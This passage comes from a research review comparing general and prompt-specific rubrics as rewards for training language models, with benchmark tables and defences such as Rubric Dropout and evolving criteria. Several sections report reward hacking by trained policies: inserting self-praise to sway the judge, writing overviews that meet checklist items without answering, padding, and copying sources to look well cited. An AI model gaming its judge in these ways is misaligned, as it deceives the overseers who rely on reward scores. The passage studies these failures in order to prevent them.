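The second stage turns specific criteria into a general rubric. It represents the meaning of each criterion as a vector, a list of numbers, and gives a set R of criteria the score

C = ½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²|R|))

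where the columns of E are the vectors, |R| is the number of criteria, I is the identity matrix and ε is a tolerance, which they set to 0.5. The determinant grows with the volume that the vectors span. A criterion that raises a new consideration points in a new direction and adds volume. A paraphrase adds almost none, and because |R| is in the denominator, it can even lower the score. The algorithm keeps adding whichever criterion raises C most. It took in ten preference pairs at a time and stopped once new batches added almost nothing, which happened after 70 pairs. By then it had about 60 criteria.

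Xie and colleagues tested the rubric on four benchmarks that measure how often a judge picks the best answer from a set: RewardBench, RewardBench2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. They compared it with a hand-written judging prompt from the Arena-Hard benchmark and with Inverse Constitutional AI, an earlier method of inferring principles from preferences.

| Guidance given to the judge (average accuracy, %) | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Claude Sonnet 4 |
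|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.84 | 82.47 | 86.33 |
| Hand-written Arena-Hard prompt | 82.25 | 82.92 | 87.77 |
| Inverse Constitutional AI | 84.45 | 83.54 | 87.75 |
| General rubric learned from 70 pairs | 84.60 | 86.26 | 88.85 |

The largest gains were on RewardBench2, where the rubric raised Qwen3-8B from 74.37% to 80.91%. A reward model from the company Skywork, based on the same small model and trained on 26 million preference pairs, reached 78.20%. This comparison somewhat favors the rubric, since another Skywork reward model of the same size, based on Llama 3.1, averaged 90.93% over the four benchmarks, higher than anything in the table. The rubric-guided judges also need more computing power, because they vote several times on each comparison. 70 pairs are enough only because the judge model has already learned a great deal about good answers, and the rubric mostly helps it apply what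 it has learned.

The choice of criteria matters less than one might expect. Qwen3-32B scored 75.55% on RewardBench2 with no rubric, 79.11% with criteria that Xie and colleagues selected at random from the pool, and 82.27% with the full method. Random selection therefore produced just over half of the full method's gain.

On JudgeBench, the learned general rubric improved all three judges by 2.6 to 5.2 points. On the same benchmark, Shen and colleagues' unrefined prompt-specific rubrics, written from the prompt alone, made both of their judges much worse, while their refined ones improved them by 18 and 7 points. The judges differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a learned general rubric beats unrefined specific ones and that refined specific ones may beat both.

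Xie and colleagues also used their rubric to label preference pairs for WildChat prompts, then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on those pairs with DPO. Viswanathan and colleagues had trained the same model on WildChat prompts using checklists. On Arena-Hard, the two trained models had almost the same win rate, 54.2% with the general rubric and 54.6% with checklists. After a statistical correction for length and formatting, the general rubric led by 57.0% to 48.4%. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, it led by 42.2% to 37.1% after a correction for length. Xie and colleagues credit criteria such as clarity and conciseness, which fits the argument that general rubrics can reduce padding in every answer. But they took the checklist figures from the earlier paper, and the two teams labelled their pairs differently. One team's judge chose directly between two answers, while the other's scored each answer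 item by item. These differences may explain part of the gap.

Work on image generation has also moved toward one general rubric. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) starts with criteria for individual examples but finds them too disjointed to guide a judge on arbitrary prompts. It therefore has a model merge them into one compact rubric, which supplies the reward for reinforcement learning. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) also learns a weight for each criterion by fitting a logistic regression to people's choices between images. A penalty drives the weights of unhelpful criteria to zero, and the method keeps only the criteria that best predict those choices.

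Learned rubrics are still limited by their data. Xie and colleagues warn that criteria learned from ordinary chat may miss what matters in specialized domains. This is a version of the main objection to general rubrics. As Li and colleagues put it, criteria fixed for a whole task may not capture what an individual question requires.

### Meta's "AI slop" experiment

In September 2026, researchers at Meta announced a result that looks like strong evidence for this objection. They were studying "AI slop", the fluent but poor writing that people associate with language models. Novaknown's news report *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) says in its opening paragraph that a judge with "a standard grading rubric" scored the model's writing above the expert's every time, so the fixed rubric seems to have failed completely.

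Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) give Meta's full account in *Aligning Autoresearch*. They removed the abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion from computer-science papers and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 served as both writers and judges. When the judges chose the better version directly, they picked the model's section in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When they scored each version against a rubric, the model's section won 100% of the time. The test set for this task was small, with 52 sections from 13 papers, and 63.5% and 84.6% match 33 and 44 wins out of 52.

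The rubrics in this test were prompt-specific, because a model wrote a new one for each missing section after reading the rest of the paper. The printed instructions call for four to six weighted criteria that name the paper's own claims, methods and results, and they discourage criteria that could apply to any paper. The 100% result is therefore evidence against one kind of prompt-specific rubric and doesn't weaken the case for a general one.

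The rubrics failed because they turned into checklists of the paper's contents, which also supports the case for one general rubric. A model could score well by cramming material from the whole paper into each section, which Li and colleagues call writing a "mini-paper". The human authors lost points for details they had deliberately left for other sections.

But broad criteria also did badly. Although the prompt for the direct comparison contained no formal rubric, it told the judges to consider clarity, precision, fit with the rest of the paper, and substance, which is close to a general rubric with four criteria. The judges still chose the model's section most of the time.

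The proposed remedy is an "expert-aligned" rubric. The Meta team assumed that the experts' sections were better and looked for criteria that would score them higher. A model called the optimizer received the current instructions for writing rubrics, the average scores of the human and model sections, and details of the cases where the human sections did worst. It then rewrote the instructions to shift the score gap in favour of the human sections, "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells". The team ran seven rounds on 32 sections and checked the results on the other 20. On those 20, the human sections started 4.2 points behind the model sections on a scale of 0 to 10. They moved ahead in the fourth round and peaked at 2.76 points ahead in the fifth.

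The best version of the instructions gives 35 to 40% of the weight to staying within the section's scope, 25 to 30% to selecting the right material, 15 to 20% to concision, and 10 to 15% to precise details that belong in the section. Li and colleagues describe the learned criteria as a small, stable set that is relatively independent of the paper. A limit on the length of the instructions encouraged this by forcing the optimizer to consolidate its criteria. Even so, the search ended up close to a general rubric although it started from paper-specific checklists and its only goal was to prefer expert writing, which is probably the best answer a defender of general rubrics can give.

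The learned instructions support one rubric per task more than one rubric for everything, because they contain separate rules for each type of section. For instance, a related-work section must not mention the paper's own method, while an introduction may sketch its contribution. Stories and Wikipedia articles needed their own instructions. A model still wrote the final criteria for each paper, so the guidance was fixed but the rubric was not.

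A search for criteria that favour human authors could also pick up signs of human authorship that have little to do with quality. The team tested for this by comparing GPT-5.6 with human papers of varying quality. Well-written papers outscored GPT-5.6 by 1.39 points, average ones by 0.95 and weak ones by 0.37, as expected if the rubric measures quality. But the team used a model, Muse Spark 1.1, to rate how well the papers were written, so this check depends partly on a model's judgement.

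The team then trained Qwen3.5-27B with GRPO, using the learned rubrics as the reward. In blind comparisons on their own papers, the researchers preferred the trained model's sections to the original model's by 16 to 2. For stories, the count was 19 to 1. Novaknown points out that this is a total of only 38 human judgments. The comparisons also didn't include a model trained on the first, paper-specific rubrics, so they don't test whether the learned criteria give a better reward. On Wikipedia articles, the score on the learned rubric rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, with human writing set at 10.

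Training on a fixed rubric can make a model's writing worse in ways the rubric does not penalize. After the first round of training on paper sections, the model's score on the rubrics it had trained on rose from 8.1 to 11.0, above the human level of 10. The team then searched for new criteria that would expose the trained model's remaining faults. It scored 7.0 on these, compared with 10.4 for the untrained model. A search for weaknesses is bound to find some, but the untrained model's higher score shows that these were largely new. A second round of training, on both sets of criteria, was needed to bring the score back up.

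The other result comes from the stories, where training on the rubric alone doubled the average sentence length from 13.4 to 27.1 words. The human writers averaged 17.1. Semicolons rose from 0.15 to 1.44 per 100 words, compared with 0.91 for the humans. The team added a small program that compares twelve such features with the human text and reduces the reward when they differ too much. This reduced the average sentence length to 19.7 words and semicolons to 0.93 per 100 words, without lowering the rubric score. The program applies the same formula to every prompt, but it needs a human-written continuation of each story.

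## The case for mixing the two or changing the rubric during training

After one round of training, the Meta team had to search for new criteria because the policy had developed faults that the first set did not penalize. Some researchers expect this to happen with any rubric that stays the same for long enough. Yang and colleagues, who developed Rubric Dropout, argue that a criterion rewarded in the same way at every step is a stable target. Once the policy finds an easy way to meet it, every later update reinforces the shortcut. A general criterion spreads the shortcut to all prompts at once, but a prompt-specific criterion is also a stable target whenever its prompt is repeated.

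On this view, a rubric's scope matters less than how developers protect it. They can add general safeguards to prompt-specific rubrics, change the rubric during training, or do both, as several systems do.

### General safeguards on top of specific rubrics

In early experiments for *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan and colleagues found that policies trained on checklists sometimes wrote a high-level overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. An overview can touch on every item in a checklist without doing what the user asked. The team therefore added one "universal requirement" to all 130,000 checklists. It requires the response to answer directly, without "excessive or off-topic information not necessary for addressing the user's instruction", and to use a tone that suits the context.

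The universal requirement always has the maximum importance weight of 100. In a checklist with four other items weighted 75 each, it makes up a quarter of the score. With nine such items its share falls to about 13%, so the safeguard gets weaker as the checklist gets longer. The requirement also breaks the team's own rule that each item should test only one thing, so a judge has to give a single score to an answer that stays on topic but gets the tone wrong.

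Other safeguards target attempts to influence the judge. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* describes earlier work by Huang and colleagues in which policies trained on rubrics began to praise their own responses. A policy would add a sentence such as "The following advice is the most relevant", and the judge often accepted the claim. Kimi K2's rule against self-justification addresses the same behavior.

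He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions, using a separate rubric for each prompt. A model trained on a small set of expert rubrics wrote these, and the researchers added further criteria to counter reward hacking. Yang and colleagues describe the added criteria as a fixed set that penalizes known failures. The training raised Maverick's score by 6.7 percentage points on a benchmark of 1,645 expert-written prompts, where an answer counts only if it meets every criterion. The training also used a judge trained on human verdicts, so the gain doesn't show how much the added criteria contributed.

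Fixed safeguards like these are cheap, but somebody has to notice a trick before writing a rule against it.

### Treating a rubric as one estimate among many

Shan and Shao see reward hacking as overfitting to one rubric, which is a single estimate of what general principles (the prior) imply for a prompt. Another competent writer would have produced a different rubric, so basing the reward on several should make it harder for a policy to exploit the chance flaws of any one, such as a loose phrase or a missing item.

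Their formula for the reward averages over the rubrics that a generator might write for prompt x:

r(x, y) = E[ A(s(c₁, x, y), …, s(c_K, x, y)) ]

Here y is the answer, s is the score on one criterion, A combines the scores, and the expectation E runs over possible rubrics. A developer could approximate this expectation by writing, say, five rubrics for the bicarbonate question and averaging the rewards. If two of the five penalized false claims, Answer B would lose points for its claim about sodium, which the single rubric did not cover.

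Averaging removes only the accidental flaws that differ from one rubric to the next. If the same model writes all five and always leaves out length, Answer B's padding still goes unpenalized. A universal requirement covers that case, because the developer includes it in every rubric. Shan and Shao present averaging over rubrics as an open hypothesis, and they don't claim that existing systems do real Bayesian updating, since most have no explicit prior or calibrated uncertainty. Using five rubrics would also require about five times as much grading.

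### Finding new criteria in pairs of answers

The approach in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* is to let the policy's own answers reveal what the rubric lacks. It starts from an existing rubric for each prompt and adds criteria at every training step:

1. The current policy answers the prompt, and so does a control model, which is either the original model or the policy from the previous step.
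2. OpenAI's o3-mini reads eight pairs of answers, one pair at a time, with the existing rubric. It looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover and for signs that an answer is gaming the rubric.
3. It turns these differences into new criteria with positive weights. Each one must come from something in the two answers, because the instructions forbid o3-mini to add criteria from its own knowledge.
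4. A model merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
5. GPT-4.1-mini grades the policy's answers on the old and new criteria together, and GRPO updates the policy.

The new criteria apply only to that step. When the prompt comes up again, the process starts over from the original rubric.

A short proof in the paper supports adding criteria. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum over every criterion that matters, and the rubric contains only some of them. Let g be the gradient, the direction in which training moves the policy, under the true reward, and let ĝ be the gradient under the rubric. Then

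‖g − ĝ‖ ≤ √(E‖∇ log π‖²) · ‖w_I‖₁

where π is the policy's probability of giving an answer and ‖w_I‖₁ is the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding a missing criterion with the right weight lowers this limit on the error. The proof assumes that the criteria already in the rubric are sound, so it offers no protection if o3-mini invents a bad one.

The experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 general prompts, with about ten human-written criteria each, and 1,864 expert science and mathematics prompts, with 18 each. The first and fifth columns below give the share of held-out prompts on which Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's, whichever answer was shown first. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions with checkable answers.

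| Reward used in training (%) | General prompts | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-corrected | Arena-Hard | Expert prompts | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.0 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 31.9 | 34.7 |
| Static rubrics by o3-mini | 52.8 | 39.5 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 46.4 | 36.6 |
| Static human rubrics | 62.2 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 51.8 | 36.2 |
| Human rubrics plus universal requirement | 59.1 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 53.3 | 36.6 |
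| Human rubrics plus criteria from single answers | 64.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 57.1 | 33.6 |
| Human rubrics plus online criteria (control: previous policy) | 68.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

The online criteria improved on static human rubrics on every reported measure, by 8.6 points on AlpacaEval and 1.9 on GPQA. With the original model as the control, the win rate on expert prompts rose further, to 61.0%. Static human rubrics mostly beat the ones o3-mini wrote before training, so the method started from a strong rubric. The results don't show how much online criteria would improve a weak one.

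The universal requirement had mixed effects. It lowered the raw AlpacaEval win rate by two points but raised the length-corrected one by 2.3, as one would expect from a rule against excess information. It improved results on Arena-Hard and slightly on the expert prompts, but lowered them by about three points on the general prompts. The online criteria beat the universal requirement on all six scores, though by only 0.1 points on length-corrected AlpacaEval.

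Part of the online method's advantage may come from having more criteria. The row for single answers shows a test of this, in which o3-mini added criteria after reading one answer from the original model, without a second answer to compare. The resulting policy matched the online method on expert prompts but did worse than the policy trained with static human rubrics on GPQA and Arena-Hard. Comparing pairs seems to help most on tasks that differ from the training prompts.

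Many of the new criteria are surprisingly general. For a question on synthesizing a chemical from glyoxal, the human rubric had 20 criteria, mostly about particular reactions. The criteria added online included being concise and not switching language halfway through. Across the dataset, about 8% of the changes concerned gaming or judging the answer as a whole, with criteria such as "avoids over-specification and over-enumeration". The method thus finds some of the faults a general rubric would penalize, but only after the policy has started to show them.

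### Keeping a store of changing criteria

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) keep new criteria for a prompt when training returns to it. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model to write deep-research reports. A rubric for such a report may need facts that the model writing the rubric doesn't know, so before training, a program searches the web with the user's question, and GPT-4.1 writes an initial rubric from the documents found. The initial criteria stay in use throughout training.

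At each step, GPT-4.1 reads all the policy's reports on a question, the material the policy found while searching, and the current rubric. It writes positive criteria for strengths or new facts that the rubric doesn't yet reward, and negative criteria for bad habits it sees across the reports. One such habit was copying source text word for word, which makes citations look precise. GPT-4.1 has an advantage over the policy because it can compare several reports and the results of several searches, while the policy writes each report from a single search.

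The list of added criteria would grow without limit, so the training code prunes it. After the judge has graded a group of reports, the code deletes any added criterion on which every report got the same score. Such a criterion adds the same amount to every reward, which cancels out of the GRPO advantage, so deleting it has no effect at that step. The code then ranks the remaining added criteria by the standard deviation of their scores and keeps a fixed number from the top. For a yes/no criterion, the standard deviation is highest when half the reports meet it.

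Deleting criteria could cause problems later, though. Once the policy stops copying its sources, the criterion against copying no longer separates the reports, so the code deletes it. If copying then returns, GPT-4.1 has to detect it again. A permanent safeguard doesn't have this weakness, and DR Tulu does include some, with separate rewards for format, search and citations that apply to every question.

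The model's average score on four research benchmarks rose from 53.9 before reinforcement learning to 65.6 after, slightly above the 64.9 of OpenAI's much more expensive Deep Research system. The final run took 27,000 GPU hours. The before-and-after comparison covers the whole training recipe, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from changing the rubrics and how much from using rubrics at all.

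Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, use a similar cycle for questions about sound recordings. Gemini 3.1 Pro listens to the recording, writes criteria, grades the policy's reasoning and replaces criteria that no longer distinguish between answers. Even with the changing rubric, the policy had an incentive to meet more criteria by reasoning at greater length, so the team added a length term, 1 − (length / reference length), to the reward for every question.

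### Scoring a random part of the rubric

Rubric Dropout changes the reward without writing anything new. At each training step, the code removes a random fraction f of the criteria, always keeping at least three, and computes the reward from the rest:

r = (Σ m_j w_j c_j) / (Σ m_j w_j)

where m_j is 1 if criterion j stays and 0 if it goes. All the answers in a GRPO group lose the same criteria, since otherwise the code would be comparing answers scored on different rubrics. The next step draws a new selection, and evaluation always uses the full rubric.

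Yang and colleagues work out what this does to the advantage. For each criterion, let d_j be the answer's verdict minus the group's average verdict. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the answer's advantage under the full rubric is proportional to Σ w_j d_j. If the code drops each criterion independently with probability f, the mean and variance become

mean = (1 − f) Σ w_j d_j and variance = f(1 − f) Σ w_j² d_j²

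Suppose two answers are each four points ahead of their group, one from a single criterion with w_j d_j = 4 and the other from four criteria with w_j d_j = 1 each. With f = 0.5, both have a mean advantage of 2, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first answer and 1 for the second. Dropout therefore gives a noisier reward to an answer that relies on one criterion, which should slow the learning of tricks that satisfy only one. Yang and colleagues offer this explanation only as an intuition.

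During training, they tracked the gold score, the gap between it and the proxy score, and the overclaim fraction (the share of criteria that the training judge accepts and the stronger judge rejects). They also tracked the full-rubric reward on the training prompts, which shows whether dropout is merely slowing the policy down.

The table gives averages over steps 400 to 600 for the eight-billion-parameter policy, on HealthBench-Hard for medicine and on a set of research questions called ResearchQA for science.

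| Training reward (%) | Gold score | Proxy–gold gap | Overclaim fraction | Full-rubric reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, no dropout | 28.2 | 40.3 | 40.4 | 98.0 |
| Medicine, 30% dropout | 29.2 | 38.7 | 38.9 | 97.8 |
| Medicine, 50% dropout | 30.1 | 38.4 | 37.2 | 97.6 |
| Medicine, reweighting | 27.0 | 40.2 | 42.2 | 97.7 |
| Science, no dropout | 50.4 | 37.2 | 37.3 | 94.8 |
| Science, 30% dropout | 56.8 | 29.9 | 29.8 | 96.3 |
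| Science, 50% dropout | 57.4 | 29.5 | 29.5 | 95.7 |

The overclaim fraction fell in all 12 comparisons, which covered three model sizes, two subjects and two dropout rates. The proxy–gold gap narrowed in ten of them and widened in the other two, which used the smallest model on medicine. At 60% dropout the benefit disappeared, probably because too little of the rubric was left to cover what matters.

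The science gains are more convincing than the medical ones. Nearly every setting had only one training run, but Yang and colleagues trained the four-billion-parameter model on medicine twice with 50% dropout. The first run scored 26.2%, three points above training without dropout, and the second scored 23.1%, slightly below it. The medical gains at the larger size are one or two points, so chance alone could explain them. On science, the two larger models gained between two and seven points.

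Dropout also slows the decline without stopping it. On science, the larger policy's gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria missing. The peaks were close, at 67.5% without dropout and 69.8% with it. Stopping at the peak without dropout would therefore give a much better policy than training to step 600 with dropout. But finding the peak requires a stronger judge to check the policy during training.

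The remaining gains came mostly from criteria about content. The science policy trained without dropout ended up writing headers and placeholder lists, and all its answers late in training reached the length limit. With 50% dropout, the pass rate rose from 41.9% to 55.9% on criteria requiring a comparison, but only from 59.5% to 63.4% on those requiring an example. This fits the idea that a policy first exploits the generic part of a supposedly prompt-specific rubric.

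Duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria state the same requirement and the code drops each with probability 0.5, all three disappear together only one time in eight. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops the whole group at once. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in all six reported comparisons. The 2.8-point gain comes from the later runs of the model that had two runs of each kind. In the earlier runs, ordinary dropout was ahead by 1.1 points.

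An alternative is to reweight the criteria, as POW3R does. It gives more weight to criteria on which the answers in a group differ most, because these carry the most information for GRPO. Yang and colleagues tested a simplified version of POW3R in a single medical run. It had the lowest gold score and the highest overclaim fraction of any run, though its proxy–gold gap was almost the same as with no intervention. The 1.2-point deficit in gold score could be due to chance. Yang and colleagues suggest that the criteria with the most varied verdicts may be the ones the policy is learning to game, so extra weight speeds up the gaming.

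If the explanation is right, the same problem could affect DR Tulu and the audio system, because both keep the criteria whose scores vary most. A criterion's scores can have a high standard deviation because it separates good answers from bad ones, or because some answers fool the judge. Unlike POW3R, these two systems can add a negative criterion to penalize the trick.

### The costs of a changing rubric

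Rubric Dropout needs no extra model calls, because the judge already grades every criterion and the code ignores some of the verdicts. The online method, which writes new criteria during training, makes eight comparisons each time it visits a prompt, so three passes through its 1,500 general prompts take 36,000 calls to o3-mini on top of the grading. At about eight new criteria per visit, those passes also produce around 36,000 criteria that no person has checked. These are harder to audit than static prompt-specific rubrics, which a developer can at least sample before training starts.

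A changing rubric is also a moving target for anyone monitoring the run. If the reward falls between two steps, the policy may have become worse or the criteria harder. Developers need a fixed test to tell these apart, such as the held-out human rubrics in the online experiments. Shan and Shao warn of feedback loops when policy and rubric adapt to each other. They suggest keeping a fixed set of answers and checking whether a criterion still ranks them as it did at the start. For criterion c at step t,

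drift(c, t) = 1 − correlation(scores at step t, scores at step 0)

They have not yet tested this measure, and it only works for criteria that last long enough to be compared with their starting point.

The remaining cost comes from groups in which every answer earns the same reward, so that GRPO learns nothing from them. New criteria are supposed to prevent this. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, measured how well they do so in a system where one model alternates between two roles. It spends a fixed number of steps training as the policy, then the same number training as the writer of rubrics. At five points in training, the team tested it on 100 prompts:

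| Training step | 200 | 400 | 600 | 800 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with identical rewards (%) | 32 | 27 | 27 | 29 | 44 |

With 100 prompts, each figure could be off by nine or ten points either way, but more than a quarter of the groups gave no signal at any checkpoint. The average score on five benchmarks rose only from 60.8 to 61.0 between steps 500 and 1,000.

Identical rewards within a group of answers can mean that the rubric fails to separate different answers, or that the policy keeps giving the same answer. The team's method, RACE, checks which is happening. If the answers differ in wording or meaning, RACE saves the best- and worst-scoring ones as training material for the rubric writer. If they are nearly the same, it discards the group. RACE switches to training the rubric writer only when too many groups have high scores with little variation, and switches back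 when the rubrics stop improving.

Under RACE, every answer still received the same reward in 24.5% of 32,653 groups, with no upward trend. These groups came from the training run, not the 100 test prompts, so the figure isn't directly comparable with those in the table. In 95.5% of the tied groups, every answer scored at least 0.8. The policy had met the criteria, at least going by the scores from the judge, a small model with 1.7 billion parameters that gave each answer one overall score.

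The way RACE trains its rubric writer can reinforce ranking mistakes. A new rubric earns a higher reward for widening the gap between two saved answers and a negative reward for reversing their order. That order comes from the old rubric, which gave the two answers nearly equal scores. If the old rubric ranked the worse answer first, the rubric writer learns to write rubrics that favor that answer more strongly, and no human label or outside check corrects the mistake.

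Training the rubric writer also increased the number of judge evaluations by 80%. Chen and colleagues updated the policy 500 times, with 512 evaluations per update, and the rubric writer 200 times, with 1,024 per update. RACE averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for alternation on a fixed schedule and 71.1 for the static rubrics refined by Shen and colleagues' method. Two other systems that train a rubric writer scored 70.8 and 68.6, below the static rubrics. All eight benchmarks have checkable answers, in subjects such as mathematics, programming and general knowledge, so they don't test whether the policy learned to exploit its judge on open-ended prompts.

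## Training the same model on each kind: the direct comparisons

A rubric that predicts experts' choices well may still train a poor model. Better evidence comes from training the same model twice, once on a general rubric and once on specific ones. Gunjal and colleagues, Li and colleagues (with ARES), Viswanathan and colleagues (in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*) and *ActReview* all made this comparison. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) made it for models that write research plans, in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) adds a comparison for agents that split a task into subtasks.

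| Study | Policy | Judge during training | Training prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | About 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, in separate runs |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-32B | 101,847 questions in ten domains |
| Viswanathan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 130,000 instructions from real chats |
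| *ActReview* | Qwen3-8B-Base, after fine-tuning on reviews | GPT-5.4 | About 4,000 weaknesses in scientific papers |
| Goel and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Qwen3-30B | 6,872 research goals from machine-learning papers |
| *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* | A four-billion-parameter model | The policy itself | Subtasks of agent tasks |

### Opposite results on HealthBench

Gunjal and colleagues trained one policy on their four-criterion general rubric, with equal weights and explicit aggregation. An early version of their paper gives exact scores for this run and for runs on prompt-specific rubrics by two different writers. The HealthBench scores below cover 1,000 conversations, and GPQA-Diamond is a 198-question subset of GPQA.

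| Reward used in training (%) | HealthBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 8.2 | 30.3 |
| Rating from 1 to 10, no rubric | 24.9 | 34.1 |
| Rating from 1 to 10 against a reference answer | 31.6 | 37.8 |
| General rubric, explicit aggregation | 24.7 | 34.9 |
| Specific rubrics by o3-mini, explicit | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Specific rubrics by GPT-4o, explicit | 29.8 | 30.3 |
| Specific rubrics by o3-mini, implicit | 31.1 | 38.6 |
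| Specific rubrics by GPT-4o, implicit | 31.9 | 36.6 |

The best run with prompt-specific rubrics beat the general rubric by 7.2 points on HealthBench, but it also used implicit aggregation. In the fair comparison, with explicit aggregation on both sides, the lead was 5.1 points when GPT-4o wrote the specific rubrics and 0.9 points when o3-mini did, so which model wrote the rubrics mattered almost as much as the kind of rubric. Gunjal and colleagues measured the headline gains in the conference version, up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, against judges that gave ratings without a rubric, so those gains don't show how specific rubrics compare with a general one.

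On GPQA-Diamond, the general-rubric run scored higher than both explicit prompt-specific runs and lower than both implicit ones. These differences are mostly noise. Each score averages four passes over the same questions, and the standard deviation across passes was as high as five points. Alibaba's standard instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 36.0%, higher than the general-rubric run and both explicit runs.

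Gunjal and colleagues also compared the two kinds under implicit aggregation, this time training on about 3,500 other HealthBench conversations. The model trained with the general rubric scored 29.0%, and the one trained with specific rubrics scored 37.2%. That 8.2-point gap is the largest lead for specific rubrics on HealthBench in any of these experiments.

Li and colleagues got the opposite result. They trained the same policy on the ARES questions with four rewards, keeping the data and GRPO settings fixed. IFEval, in the table below, tests whether a model's output meets constraints that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required keyword.

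| Reward used in training (%) | HealthBench | WritingBench | IFEval | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without a rubric | 44.43 | 38.84 | 34.20 | 49.53 |
| Similarity to the reference answer | 50.13 | 37.12 | 10.54 | 46.25 |
| General rubric | 45.97 | 39.19 | 45.66 | 51.79 |
| Specific rubrics | 41.45 | 38.24 | 54.88 | 52.69 |

The general rubric led by 4.5 points on HealthBench, and the specific rubrics led by 9.2 points on IFEval. The 95% confidence intervals are well apart on both benchmarks, but they overlap on WritingBench and on the average. The specific rubrics' small lead on the average comes entirely from IFEval. On the other six benchmarks, which include mathematics, coding and general knowledge, the general rubric led by about half a point.

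The IFEval result is still good evidence for specific rubrics, because a program scores the answers and can't be swayed by persuasive writing. But Li and colleagues give accuracy, completeness and clarity as example criteria for their general rubric. None of these covers whether the answer followed the instructions, which a general rubric could easily include. The ARES questions also come from informative documents and mostly test knowledge, so it is unclear how they would teach a model to count words. The specific rubrics may just have harmed instruction following less than the other rewards did. Two of those rewards left the policy worse at IFEval than a model that had only continued pretraining on the source documents, which scored 39.39%.

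### Why HealthBench gives two answers

Both studies include a baseline model trained with a judge that had no rubric. On HealthBench, the models trained with a general rubric scored close to this baseline, 0.2 points below it in Gunjal and colleagues' study and 1.5 points above it in Li and colleagues'. Models trained with specific rubrics and explicit aggregation scored 0.7 to 4.9 points above the baseline in one study and 3.0 points below it in the other. The studies therefore disagree mainly about the effect of specific rubrics, and differences in the wording of the two general rubrics probably explain little of the disagreement.

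Aggregation can't explain it either. The explicit runs in *Rubrics as Rewards* add up separate verdicts, as ARES does, and they still favoured specific rubrics. Implicit aggregation only makes the lead of specific rubrics look bigger.

A better explanation may be that the specific rubrics contained more information. Gunjal and colleagues' specific rubrics were based on reference answers, while the judge using the general rubric had only its own knowledge. In the runs on HealthBench conversations, the model scored 35.9% when trained with these rubrics, 32.0% with specific rubrics written without reference answers, and 29.0% with the general rubric. On these figures, the reference answers account for somewhat more than half of the specific rubrics' lead.

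But the ARES rubrics had the same advantage. Gemini wrote each one together with the reference answer, with access to the source document, and the policy trained on them still did worse than one trained by a judge with no rubric and no reference. Rewarding similarity to the reference answer gave the highest HealthBench score of all, so the information was useful, but somehow it was not conveyed through the rubrics.

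The one medical rubric that Li and colleagues print suggests how this could happen. It gives ten points for identifying the virus involved and deducts ten for missing a distinction between the amino acids arginine and lysine. A policy trained on criteria like these learns to include details that happened to be in the source document. HealthBench's physicians also reward clear communication and attention to the user's situation. But this is only one example, and Li and colleagues didn't test whether such criteria caused the low score.

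HealthBench grades each answer against criteria written for that particular conversation, so it might favour policies trained on specific rubrics. That advantage could have helped them in *Rubrics as Rewards*, especially in the runs that trained on HealthBench conversations. It can't explain the ARES result, where those policies did worse on the same benchmark.

Differences in the training data fit the pattern better. Specific rubrics led by 8.3 points when the training prompts came from HealthBench itself, and by 0.9 to 5.1 points when they were other medical questions. They trailed by 4.5 points in ARES, where only 14% of the questions were medical. Perhaps specific criteria mainly teach a model what good answers to similar prompts contain, while general criteria such as "complete" and "accurate" carry over more easily to a new field. If so, specific rubrics would be a better choice for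 a developer who knows what users will ask. But this explanation rests on only three data points, and the runs with the largest lead also used a different kind of aggregation.

The judges could matter too. When Gunjal and colleagues tested judges on pairs of answers, rubrics helped the smaller ones most, so a more capable judge should gain less from having the facts written out. If Qwen3-32B knows more medicine than GPT-4o-mini, it would need the specific criteria less. This would shrink the advantage of specific criteria, but it wouldn't explain why they did worse than no rubric.

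Finally, some of the disagreement may be due to chance. Li and colleagues' confidence intervals cover uncertainty in the evaluation, but not variation between training runs. Two runs of the same recipe by Yang and colleagues ended 3.1 points apart on HealthBench-Hard. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, what appears to be one recipe scores 37.2% in one table and 35.9% in another. The 0.9-point lead is smaller than both of these gaps, so it isn't good evidence of a difference, and even leads of four or five points need to be replicated.

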